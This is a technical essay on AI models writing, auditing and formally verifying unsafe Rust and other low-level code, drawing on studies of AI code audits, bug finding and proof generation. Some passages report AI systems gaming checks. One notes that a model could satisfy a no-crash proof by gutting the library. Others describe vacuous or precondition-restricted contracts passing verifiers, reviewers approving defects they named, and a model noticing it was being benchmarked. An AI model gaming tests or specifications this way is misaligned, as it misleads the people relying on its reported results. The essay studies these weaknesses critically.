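The Rust project lets contributors to its compiler use AI models for some work, but rustc-dev-guide's *Writing LLM-created code* requires them to write soundness-critical code themselves. They must also write their own safety comments, which explain why the conditions of an unsafe operation hold. An AI model may review soundness-critical code but not write it from scratch. Contributors who are unsure what counts as soundness-critical are to discuss it with their reviewer, and they have to find a willing reviewer before they start.

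The guide's two main reasons for caution are the volume of AI-written changes and the author's lack of understanding. It tells contributors to ask which invariants the existing code has and whether their change preserves them. `PathString` shows why safety comments matter. Someone writing one for `slice` would have to explain why the bytes still exist, and would find nothing in the type that ensures it. An AI model could write a fluent comment claiming that the caller keeps the buffer alive, and a reviewer would then have to find out whether anyone had checked the claim.

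Human authorship doesn't guarantee that code is sound, though. People left out the condition in `MutexGuard` and introduced the hole in the borrow checker that lasted 11 years. The rule mainly ensures that at least one person has thought about each unsafe operation before a reviewer sees it. That is easier to require of a compiler, where one mistake can affect every Rust program, than of a company that wants to translate half a million lines in 11 days. For AI review, rustc-dev-guide recommends that contributors have a different AI model look for faults before they submit a change, while in Bun's rewrite copies of Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Two copies of one model seem more likely than two different models to miss the same faults, though whether AI review can replace human review is a separate question.

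Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's principal designers, is more optimistic. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) argues that Rust suits AI agents because its compiler catches many mistakes that tests miss. In Matsakis's experience, an agent's program often passes the first few tests, then fails the next one in a way that is hard to explain, because the agent misunderstood the logic. Strict types rule out some of these failures in advance. Agents are also good at tuning a program's speed, and Rust gives them many details to adjust. Matsakis quotes the Rust programmer David Tolnay, who says Meta's engineers have written twice as much of the company's own Rust code in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

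Bun's rewrite supports much of this. The compiler reported 16,000 specific errors for the AI models to work on, and a bounds check turned an old memory error into a panic. Matsakis also accepts that type systems have limits, since they can show "the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". In unsafe code, even showing the absence of bugs depends on the signatures being right. The borrow checker enforces the lifetimes that a programmer declares, and in `PathString` the necessary one was missing. An AI model working through a list of compiler errors can remove a lifetime error by correcting the code or by replacing a reference with a raw pointer. Either change makes the program compile, but if the model uses a raw pointer, the compiler cannot warn the next caller.

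## AI models as auditors of unsafe code

AI models now write changes to projects like Bun faster than people can read them, so AI models also do much of the reviewing. Three audits from late 2026 show how well they find faults in unsafe code and in the compilers and verifiers that other software relies on. People wrote most of the audited code, so the results are good evidence of what AI reviewers can find but only indirect evidence of whether they would catch mistakes in AI-written code.

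### Misplaced trust in the standard library

Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched Rust's standard library with Hyenas, a research version of the company's AI vulnerability scanner. Bae, who also led the work on Rudra, reports that the search found several memory-safety bugs, including some that purely safe code can trigger. Bae groups the bugs by what the unsafe code wrongly relied on: other code not panicking, callers' implementations being correct, or the underlying system. Rudra looked for the first two patterns in 2020, and six years later they still occur in some of the most closely reviewed Rust code.

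The third pattern is hard to spot because the Rust code looks correct. The function below, an invented example, gets a name from the system.

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    // Copies as much of the name as fits in the buffer.
    // Returns the length of the whole name.
    fn os_name(buf: *mut u8, size: usize) -> usize;
}

pub fn name() -> Vec<u8> {
    let mut v = Vec::with_capacity(16);
    unsafe {
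        let n = os_name(v.as_mut_ptr(), 16);
        v.set_len(n);
    }
    v
}
```

For a 12-byte name, `os_name` writes 12 bytes and returns 12, and the result is correct. For a 40-byte name, it writes only the first 16 bytes but returns 40. `set_len` then sets the `Vec`'s length to 40 when it has room for 16, and a caller who prints the name reads 24 bytes past the end of the block.

Some real C functions, including `snprintf`, report lengths this way. Comparing `n` with 16 before calling `set_len` fixes the bug. But a reviewer has to know what `os_name` returns, and that is often documented in another project's manual. An AI model was probably trained on that manual, and Bae concludes that it is now feasible to find bugs at the system boundary.

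FORGE's results show that AI models can find soundness bugs that experts overlooked. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, by Marius Momeu and Koushik Sen, points out that the evaluations of FORGE and other recent auditors did not measure how repeatable such an audit is or how different AI models compare.

### Twenty-four audits of one library

Momeu and Sen measured both on `git2`, the human-written Rust interface to libgit2. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download. They kept the tools the same, varied only the model and one file of instructions, and ran each combination three times. The 24 audits cost $87 in total and produced 838 findings.

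Another AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded every finding without knowing which AI model or instructions had produced it. It rated only one of the 838 false. No person graded any findings, and Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the same company as one of the auditors, so this figure needs outside support. Some comes from running the programs that the auditors had stored as evidence. In a random sample of 50 findings, 33 had such a program, and 31 of those programs reproduced the stored result.

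An audit with few false reports can still miss defects. The audits found 51 distinct defects missing from the project's public bug list, and 15 of these appeared in only one audit. DeepSeek's three audits without special instructions found 18, 0 and 14 new defects, with none in common. When Momeu and Sen told it to continue until it had 25 good findings, the numbers rose to 30, 30 and 22. Claude Opus 5.5 did not respond to such targets. When asked for at least 60 findings, it stopped after 16 minutes with 26. An AI audit that finds nothing new is therefore weak evidence that a library is sound, and several short audits are probably more useful than one long one.

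The auditors also rarely looked at the documented conditions of unsafe functions. They found no new cases in which those conditions were insufficient unless Momeu and Sen asked for them, and even then found at most three per audit. Some repairs, like the one to Bun's `PathString`, make safety depend on a sentence in a comment, and AI auditors seem unlikely to check such a sentence unless told to.

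Some of the audits partly measured how well the auditors could look up known bugs, because they could read `git2`'s public bug list, which included earlier reports from the same researchers. In 15 of DeepSeek's 18 audits, its reasoning included a statement that it was taking part in a benchmark, and several audits reproduced the listed bugs before searching for others. Momeu and Sen therefore compared the audits on defects that were not on the list.

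### From one library to sixteen

The researchers then built the most useful instructions into Crustify, their tool for moving C code to Rust, and audited 16 widely used libraries. Most were interfaces to C or C++ code, including OpenSSL, SQLite and the V8 JavaScript engine. They confirmed 284 findings: 225 cases of undefined behaviour, 36 insufficient conditions on unsafe functions, and 23 differences from how the underlying library behaves. The median audit cost $44.

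One bug was in `ssh2`, which lets Rust programs make secure connections through the C library libssh2. Its `auth_methods` function returns text that belongs to libssh2, and libssh2 frees that text the next time a program calls the function. Safe code can call `auth_methods` twice and then print the first result, which reads freed memory. The function takes only a shared reference to the connection, so the borrow checker detects no conflict. The mistake is the same as in the queue that Qin and colleagues described, but a reviewer has to read the C code as well to see it in `ssh2`.

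Momeu and Sen reported 83 of the 284 findings. Maintainers have so far fixed 26, including all ten in the Lua interface `mlua`, and have rejected none. Another 30 had been fixed independently by the time the researchers checked again. These responses are better evidence that the findings are real than the AI judge's grades are.

An audit of the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces took less than two hours and produced 15 more findings, 11 of them undefined behaviour. Each arises only when kernel code uses an interface in a particular way, and the researchers did not show that an ordinary program could reach any of them.

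### A failing Miri test as a filter

AI models can produce many false reports, which waste maintainers' time. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that some models detect nearly every real bug but also report plausible faults in correct code. For much unsafe Rust, running Miri is an easy way to remove such reports.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, Davidoff (2026) has GPT-5.5 read a library and look for possible memory errors. For each suspected error, the model writes a small test that should trigger it and runs the test in Miri. If Miri reports undefined behaviour, Davidoff can send the maintainers the test as proof. Otherwise, Davidoff never has to read about the suspected error.

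Davidoff has reported dozens of issues since starting to use GPT-5.5 this way. The most serious was an out-of-bounds write in `jxl-grid`, part of an image decoder. It occurs only with very large images on 32-bit systems, and Davidoff's earlier fuzzing had missed it.

Davidoff's claim that Miri "completely eliminates false positives" is nearly right, but the test has to be one that an outside caller could have written, without access to private fields. For a similar reason, Momeu and Sen require any program that demonstrates a fault in a safe interface to contain no unsafe code, which the compiler can enforce. The aliasing model also matters. Davidoff switched Miri from Stacked Borrows to Tree Borrows because Stacked Borrows produced what seemed to be false alarms.

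The filter also removes some real bugs, because an AI model may correctly suspect a bug but fail to write a test for it. With the full instructions, which required stored evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 left 91 suspected bugs out of its reports, and 28 of them were real. Without instructions, it left out 124, of which 13 were real.

Miri also cannot detect many faults in unsafe code. The following table shows how Momeu and Sen confirmed the 225 cases of undefined behaviour in the 16 libraries.

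| Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 119 |
| ThreadSanitizer | 22 |
| Miri | 14 |
| BorrowSanitizer | 13 |
| Other, mainly crashes, Valgrind and failed checks | 57 |

Miri confirmed only 14 because most of the programs call C or C++ code. The sanitizers are a reasonable substitute, but a clean sanitizer run is a weaker reason to discard a report than a clean Miri run.

No general tool can filter reports of faults that break rules set outside the language, such as a sandbox's policy or a kernel verifier's conditions. Even whether a safety comment is adequate can be a matter of judgement. Of 17 findings about the conditions on unsafe functions, Claude Fable 5.2 rated 14 as trivial, while a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated 14 as real defects.

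### What knowing the invariant is worth

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break a rule about how a program should behave without necessarily crashing it or corrupting memory. The rule is often an invariant that nobody wrote down.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the experiment, which used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the Rust image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and ran each of four methods three times per bug. In half of the trials, they also told the model which invariant the code violated.

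Two of the methods relied mostly on the AI model's reasoning. In agentic code review, the model read the code and tested possible bugs it found. In informal proof, it tried to show step by step that the code was correct, and any step it could not justify would point to a bug. The other two methods combined the model with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine.

To score a trial, the researchers ran the AI model's test inputs on both the old and the fixed versions. If any input gave different results, they counted the bug as found. This is a good filter for an experiment, but it doesn't work for new bugs, because they have no fixed version yet.

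| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates its contribution, because the AI model found those bugs while reading the source and the engine confirmed only two.

Knowing the invariant nearly doubled the success of code review, and informal proofs went from catching fewer than half the bugs to catching all of them. This is a strong argument for writing invariants down. Someone who reads Jung's `evil` method without a comment has to work out from the rest of the code that `len` must never exceed the number of initialised elements. If that rule is written beside the field, the reader only has to check each method that changes `len`. Most of the unsafe functions that Rao and colleagues examined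 in three Rust operating systems had no such comment, so reviewers of that code would be working without the invariant, as in the first column.

Ordinary comments would probably help less than these figures suggest, because the researchers supplied the one invariant that the code broke, which also told the AI model where to look. A real library has many invariants, most of which hold, and some of its comments are out of date.

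Newer AI models are also better at inferring the rules on their own. When reviewing code without being given the invariant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* ("Linux, there are questions for your inspector") that newer models remember some of the old bugs, so memory may explain some of the improvement.

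### New faults in a compiler, a verifier and a chip

Anthropic's team also used these methods to look for unknown bugs. It asked Claude to prove that programs the Rust compiler accepts are safe, and the attempts produced several dozen counterexamples. One of them is issue 160525 in the Rust project's bug list. It is a separate bug from issue 164250, which allows short-lived references where only long-lived ones belong.

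*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the bug works. In a five-line program, an array inside another array has an element that is a number stored in its own block of memory. The program takes an exclusive reference to that element, which requires two indexes. While calculating the second index, it moves the inner array out and drops it, which frees the number. The borrow checker fails to connect the move with the reference, so the program is left with a reference to freed memory.

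The program contains no unsafe code and Miri reports the error, so this bug passes the same filter as a fault in a library. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and asked experienced Rust developers to check the example before he filed it on 4 August. Other contributors traced the bug to a change made in April 2019. The bug was still open on 3 December, when someone was working on a fix. The researchers are holding back more candidates until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

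Informal proofs also uncovered more than 100 soundness bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, the part that decides which small programs the kernel will run. Antipov describes one of them, CVE-2026-98041, which had been there since 2020 and could give an ordinary user greater privileges. The verifier knew that a certain pointer could not be null (zero), and wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit pointer can be valid even if half of its bits are all zeros:

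```text
whole pointer    0x0000000500000000    not zero
lower 32 bits            0x00000000    zero
```

A program that compares only the lower half with zero can therefore take a branch that the verifier treats as impossible, which is how the verifier came to accept a dangerous memory read. Veritas, Lyu and colleagues' fuzzer, had found three cases in which the verifier accepted unsafe programs. The two counts are hard to compare because not every gap in a proof leads to a usable attack. Kernel developers have received all of Anthropic's reports and have been releasing fixes for several months, including one for the flaw that allowed the memory read.

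Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips that checks firmware before the chip runs it. An attacker who already controlled another part of the chip could replace the firmware between the check and its use. Review also found a flaw in macOS that let any local user take over system files. Caliptra's developers and Apple have fixed their respective flaws. Neither flaw depends on corrupting memory, so Miri and the sanitizers would not have confirmed them.

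In the old program versions they tested, the researchers also found 316 bugs that were not among the original 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, which is fairly good evidence that the methods find real bugs. Anthropic is still reporting the other 127.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

AI review is less useful if the reviewer misses the same problems as the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises this objection to using related AI models to write and review code. Such models have learned from much the same data, and without a separate specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

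A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 200 unsafe blocks, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault, and two reviewers who each catch 90% of faults. If *s* is the chance that both miss a given fault, then

P(at least one fault survives) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × *s*)²⁰⁰

| Overlap between the reviews | *s* | Chance that a fault survives |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | about 2% |
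| The second misses half of what the first missed | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | about 10% |
| Both miss the same faults | 0.1 | about 18% |

Without any review, the chance would be about 87%. One review reduces it to 18%, and a second review that misses exactly the same things leaves it there.

Most measurements of shared errors use questions with fixed answers, not code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of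 the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The overlap in errors varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. In four pairs, the share of these questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%. Using a different AI model as the reviewer can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, and the company that made it is a poor guide to how much it will help.

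Momeu and Sen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much audits' misses overlap in unsafe Rust. Claude Opus 5.5's three audits without instructions missed, on average, 59% of the 51 new defects. When one of these audits missed a defect, each of the others also missed it about 76% of the time. That figure would have been about 59% if the misses were independent and 100% if they were identical, so the audits were about two-fifths of the way from independent to identical. With the same overlap, a fault in the example above would have a 9% chance of surviving. The estimate is based on one library. It also leaves out defects that no audit found, so the true overlap is probably greater.

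The estimate also compares reviewers with each other, but the objection is about a reviewer and an author. A reviewer that catches 90% of people's mistakes may catch fewer of those made by a similar AI model. If both reviewers in the example caught only 70%, the chance that a fault survives would be about 16%, even if their misses were independent. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites some evidence for this concern. AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, usually with good reason, but this preference does harm when those answers are wrong.

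AI reviewers catch some of the mistakes that AI models make in code, as they did in Bun's translation and in *Crustify*'s interfaces, but nobody has measured what share they miss in unsafe Rust.

A reviewer can also notice a fault and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong changes, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the affected behaviour as outside the task's requirements. For unsafe code, a team could avoid some of these errors by rejecting any change whose review names a safety condition that nothing ensures.

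### Making the reviewer's assumptions testable

A reviewer's written reasons can help later reviewers find what the first one missed. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has AI agents record the reasons for each judgement and the files they relied on. If one of those files changes, an automatic check fails until an agent reconsiders the judgement. Other agents, perhaps using a better model, can also recheck the reasons later. This would help with edits like the change from `<` to `<=`, which leave the unsafe block unchanged but break something it relies on. But the automatic check can't verify that the reasons are correct, so a misunderstanding shared by the agents could persist for a long time.

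*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the AI model's reasons for judging code secure. The model must write the assumption behind each such judgment into the program as an assertion, a check that fails if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the check fail. Luo and colleagues chose a fuzzer because they expect a second AI model to overlook the same cases as the first.

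Their main example is Little CMS, a C library that converts colours. One function checks that a pixel format matches a colour space, but it accepts a special "any" format without comparing the channel counts. A reader would naturally assume that the check guarantees equal counts. An attacker can combine a 13-channel format with a one-channel colour space, and a later function then reads past the end of a four-byte buffer.

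A fuzzer is unlikely to reach that read by chance, and an AI model could easily accept the check as sufficient. An assertion that the two channel counts are equal fails much earlier, as soon as the program combines the format with the colour space. A failure can also mean that the assumption was wrong and the code is fine. The AI model then corrects the assertion and the fuzzer runs again.

The method found 34% to 370% more bugs than two other leading AI systems on two sets of known vulnerabilities. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed. It worked with widely available AI models, so a better procedure may provide some of the benefit of a stronger model.

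Assertions suit rules about numbers, such as the rule that a `Vec`'s length must not exceed its capacity, but a fuzzer checks them only on the inputs it tries. An ordinary assertion also can't test whether the program has freed the memory behind a `PathString`, because the address stays the same. Ruling out that kind of fault for every caller requires either a type that the compiler can check or a proof.

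## Machine-checked proofs of low-level code

Until recently, proofs about real software took too much work for most projects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. AI models have greatly reduced that work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler. The researchers guided it but wrote none of the proof code. Human experts had spent several months on an earlier proof of about 4,200 lines for the same compiler.

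### Trusting a checker instead of the author

The process starts with a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do or must never do. An AI model or a person can then write the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Otherwise, whoever wrote it has to try again. The checker is a small program that works the same way for every proof, so experts can examine it once and nobody has to read the proofs.

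Kleppmann concludes that AI-written code with a proof is better than human-written code without one, and that people could stop reading the proven code. If an AI model makes up a step in the proof, the proof checker rejects it. If Kleppmann is right, the Rust project would have less reason to insist that people write soundness-critical code themselves. The first version of Bun's `PathString` was unsound, so no AI model could have written a valid proof of its soundness.

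A proof still leaves several things to trust.

| What remains trusted | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The specification | It omits something that users rely on |
| The checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof |
| The model of the machine | The real processor or operating system behaves differently |
| The tools between source and binary | The compiler turns correct source code into faulty machine code |

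Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move to the specification, since someone has to check that the proved property is the one that matters. But writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, so he still counts this as progress.

### Checking every input with Kani

Kani takes less work than a full proof. It translates Rust code into a logical problem, and a solver looks for inputs that break a rule. The programmer writes a harness, which is like a unit test but uses symbols that stand for all possible values. The harness below checks `checksum`, the function that adds up the first `len` bytes of an array without checking that the array is that long.

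```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(5)]
fn check_checksum() {
    let d: [u8; 3] = kani::any();   // any three bytes
    let len: usize = kani::any();   // any length
    kani::assume(len <= 4);         // but no more than 4
    checksum(&d, len);
}
```

This covers about 84 million combinations of array and length, and Kani reports that a length of 4 leads to a read past the end. The tests that passed under Miri did not include that length.

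Kani is a bounded model checker, like ESBMC, and 5 is its limit for the loop. If a permitted length needed more rounds, Kani would report a failure, so the limit can't hide a bug. But an assumption can hide one. If someone changes `len <= 4` to `len <= 3`, the harness passes even though `checksum` is still unsound. A programmer can avoid the limit by supplying a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every round. Kani then covers any number of rounds, though it doesn't prove that the loop ends.

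Programmers can also give a function a contract, made up of a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the function guarantees in return. To check the function, Kani assumes the precondition and tests whether the postcondition holds. When it checks a caller, it tests whether the caller meets the precondition.

### The campaign to verify Rust's standard library

In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues describe what they believe is the largest verification campaign for any software library. The Rust Foundation has run it since November 2024 as an open contest with cash rewards. The standard library has about 34,000 functions, of which about 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are safe but contain unsafe code.

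In the first 15 months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand. This was too slow to cover the library, so the team built Autoharness, a tool that generates a harness for any function whose inputs Kani can represent. By March 2026 it had produced these results:

| Kind of function | Harnesses generated | Verified | Verified with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 184 |
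| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 67 |
| Total | 16,748 | 11,970 | 295 |

The total is about 35% of the library, but most of it is safe functions with no unsafe code of their own. The 970 in the second row matter more for soundness and make up roughly a third of the functions of that kind. The results for unsafe functions are harder to interpret. Of the 806 that passed, 622 had no contract and passed on every possible input. Either they are harmless in the ways Kani checks, or Kani can't detect what makes them dangerous. Cook and colleagues treat these 622 as candidates for human review. They consider contracts the strongest guarantee in the campaign. About 3% of the library, or 989 functions, has a verified contract, and 694 of these came from harnesses written by hand.

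Kani checks for out-of-bounds accesses, null and dangling pointers, uses of uninitialised memory, and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code. It doesn't check for data races, violations of the aliasing rules or misuse of assembly code. It also doesn't check whether a function preserves a type's safety invariant. For Jung's `evil` method, Kani could warn that adding 2 might overflow the integer, but not that the new length is wrong.

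Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they were generic and Kani needs a specific type. Much of the code for strings, vectors and iterators is therefore still unverified. Nobody has completed either of the two contest tasks about concurrency.

The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign that Miri and the library's other tests work well. But Microsoft's FORGE Lab later found several in the same library. Bugs that involve panics or implementations supplied by callers often occur in generic functions. Kani also needs a separate model for each outside function that Rust calls. The campaign's result may therefore reflect which functions it could check more than how few bugs the library had.

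A few of the proofs are much stronger. Contributors used VeriFast, a tool based on separation logic, to verify 19 functions of `LinkedList`, which uses raw pointers heavily. The proof covers lists of any length and any caller that obeys the typing rules, as RustBelt's proofs do. But VeriFast doesn't yet check all the aliasing rules for exclusive references, so the proof could miss some undefined behaviour.

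### AI-written contracts

Writing contracts takes experts a lot of time, so Cook and colleagues tried using AI models to translate the library's safety comments into contracts. They still review each contract by hand. In *KAPILOT*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how well a more elaborate version of this idea works.

The KaPilot system starts from a function's documentation rather than its code, because a specification derived from faulty code tends to repeat the fault. One AI agent extracts a list of safety requirements, sometimes by following references to other pages. For example, most of the conditions for `offset_from_unsigned` are in the documentation of another function. Other agents write a contract, compare it with the list and run Kani. If Kani reports an error, they revise the contract. The system repeats this process several times and combines the best parts of the results.

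Wang and colleagues give the example of a contract for `strlen`, which counts the bytes in text before the zero byte that marks its end. The precondition is that the buffer is readable and contains a zero byte, and the postcondition is that the byte at the returned position is zero. The harness covers every possible 32-byte buffer, so Kani's result applies to text of up to 31 bytes, although the contract allows far longer text.

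The team tested KaPilot on 54 unsafe functions that already had contracts to compare with, and on 70 that did not.

| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| KaPilot produced a contract that Kani verified, first set | 48 of 54 (88.9%) |
| The contract was as good as the existing one or better, first set | 31 of 54 (57.4%) |
| KaPilot produced a contract that Kani verified, second set | 50 of 70 (71.4%) |

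Of the 48 successes in the first set, 17 (about a third) fell short of the existing contract even though Kani had accepted them. The second set had no existing contracts for comparison, so the same share could be inadequate without anyone noticing. AutoSpec, an earlier system that works from the code, still did much worse, matching or beating the existing contract for 14 fewer functions.

A contract can also pass verification because its precondition is impossible to satisfy. If a precondition requires a length to be both less than 3 and more than 5, no input meets it, so Kani has nothing to check and reports no errors. KaPilot checks for such contradictions whenever verification succeeds.

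### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the startup Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, the small programs that feed generated data to a library during fuzzing. Many open-source projects already have these for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results, and Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method:

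1. The team compiles a library and its fuzz harness into a single program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer turn memory errors and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, the current name of the Coq proof checker.
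4. Rocq accepts or rejects the proof. If Claude finds a real bug, it fixes the library and proves the statement for the new version.

In the last step, the AI model could cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

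Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic is developing a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") puts the total at about 180 million. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks. seL4 took 20 person-years, though its developers proved much more about their code.

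Each proof covers inputs under 64 MB, though the team can raise that limit by repeating the proof. Each also assumes a program with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while it runs. Few people use the proved libraries this way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run them on x86 or ARM processors and load a different version of the standard C library at run time. The machine code they run is therefore not the code that Claude proved safe.

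Proving that a sandbox or monitor can't crash is useful but far from enough. Such a proof would rule out the kind of message that stops a monitor while an agent carries on working, but a monitor can approve every request without crashing. The `chmod` command in uutils didn't crash when it failed to recognise the path to the whole system, and the eBPF verifier doesn't crash when it accepts a dangerous program. A no-crash proof would cover such faults only if someone added an assertion to the harness to detect them. Some of the fuzz harnesses contain checks like this, for example compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

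### One sequence of calls

A fuzz harness also tends to use a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented C library that reads data in pieces. A handle `h` records the size of the data (`cap`) and how far the caller has read (`pos`). This is the core of the reading function:

```c
if (len > h->cap)
    len = h->cap;          // should be h->cap - h->pos
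memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
h->pos += len;
```

Suppose there are 64 bytes of data and the caller asks for 40 bytes twice. The first call reads bytes 0 to 39. The second passes the check because 40 is less than 64, then reads bytes 40 to 79, of which the last 16 are past the end. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so `pos` is always 0 when it reads and the bug never appears. Claude could produce a valid proof that this harness never crashes, and someone who saw the library labelled "verified" would probably assume that reading twice was safe.

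Lim and colleagues compared harnesses for 29 of the real libraries. On average, the fuzz harnesses called 22.1% of a library's public functions. The team had AI agents write replacements that use the input bytes to choose any sequence of calls the library's documentation allows. The replacements call 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them has exposed new bugs.

Nobody has yet proved that the new harnesses never crash. This will be harder because the AI model can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls. It has to find an invariant that holds after any number of calls, such as "`pos` never exceeds `cap`", and prove that every function preserves it. The safety invariant of a `Vec` plays the same role in a soundness proof. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 public functions, and a harness for them all would be too large for people to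 review properly.

For a C library, someone has to work out from the documentation which sequences of calls are legal. A safe Rust interface leaves less room for interpretation, because every sequence that compiles without unsafe code is legal.

### A contract that verifies an unsound function

A correct tool can verify a function's contract even if the function is unsound. For example, an AI model asked to make `checksum` pass Kani might add a precondition.

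```rust
#[cfg_attr(kani, kani::requires(len <= data.len()))]
pub fn checksum(data: &[u8], len: usize) -> u32 {
    // same body as before
}

#[cfg(kani)]
#[kani::proof_for_contract(checksum)]
#[kani::unwind(4)]
fn verify_checksum() {
    let d: [u8; 3] = kani::any();
    let len: usize = kani::any();
    checksum(&d, len);
}

fn main() {
    println!("{}", checksum(&[1, 2, 3], 4));
}
```

Kani assumes the precondition, so it considers only lengths from 0 to 3 and finds no error. But the ordinary compiler ignores the contract, so `main`, which contains no unsafe code, compiles without errors or warnings and reads a byte past the end of the array.

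The same precondition would be correct on an unsafe function, but on a safe function it excludes exactly the inputs that make the function unsound. Kani would catch the mistake in `main` if `main` had its own harness, but the library's author can't write harnesses for other people's programs. A reviewer can find this kind of error quickly by looking for safe functions whose contracts restrict what safe code may pass to them.

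### How often specifications fall short

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in AI-written Dafny programs. They reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 164 simple programming tasks, ten times each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the system, whose example prompt contained no postcondition.

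The researchers' own system requires every program to refer to a specification and then translates the program into Rust. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any result that is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Unsafe code that used such a weakly specified result as an array index could read past the end of the array.

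Mathematicians have the same difficulty, even though their statements are often shorter and clearer than software specifications. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The proofs in those files could all be valid and still not support the papers' claims.

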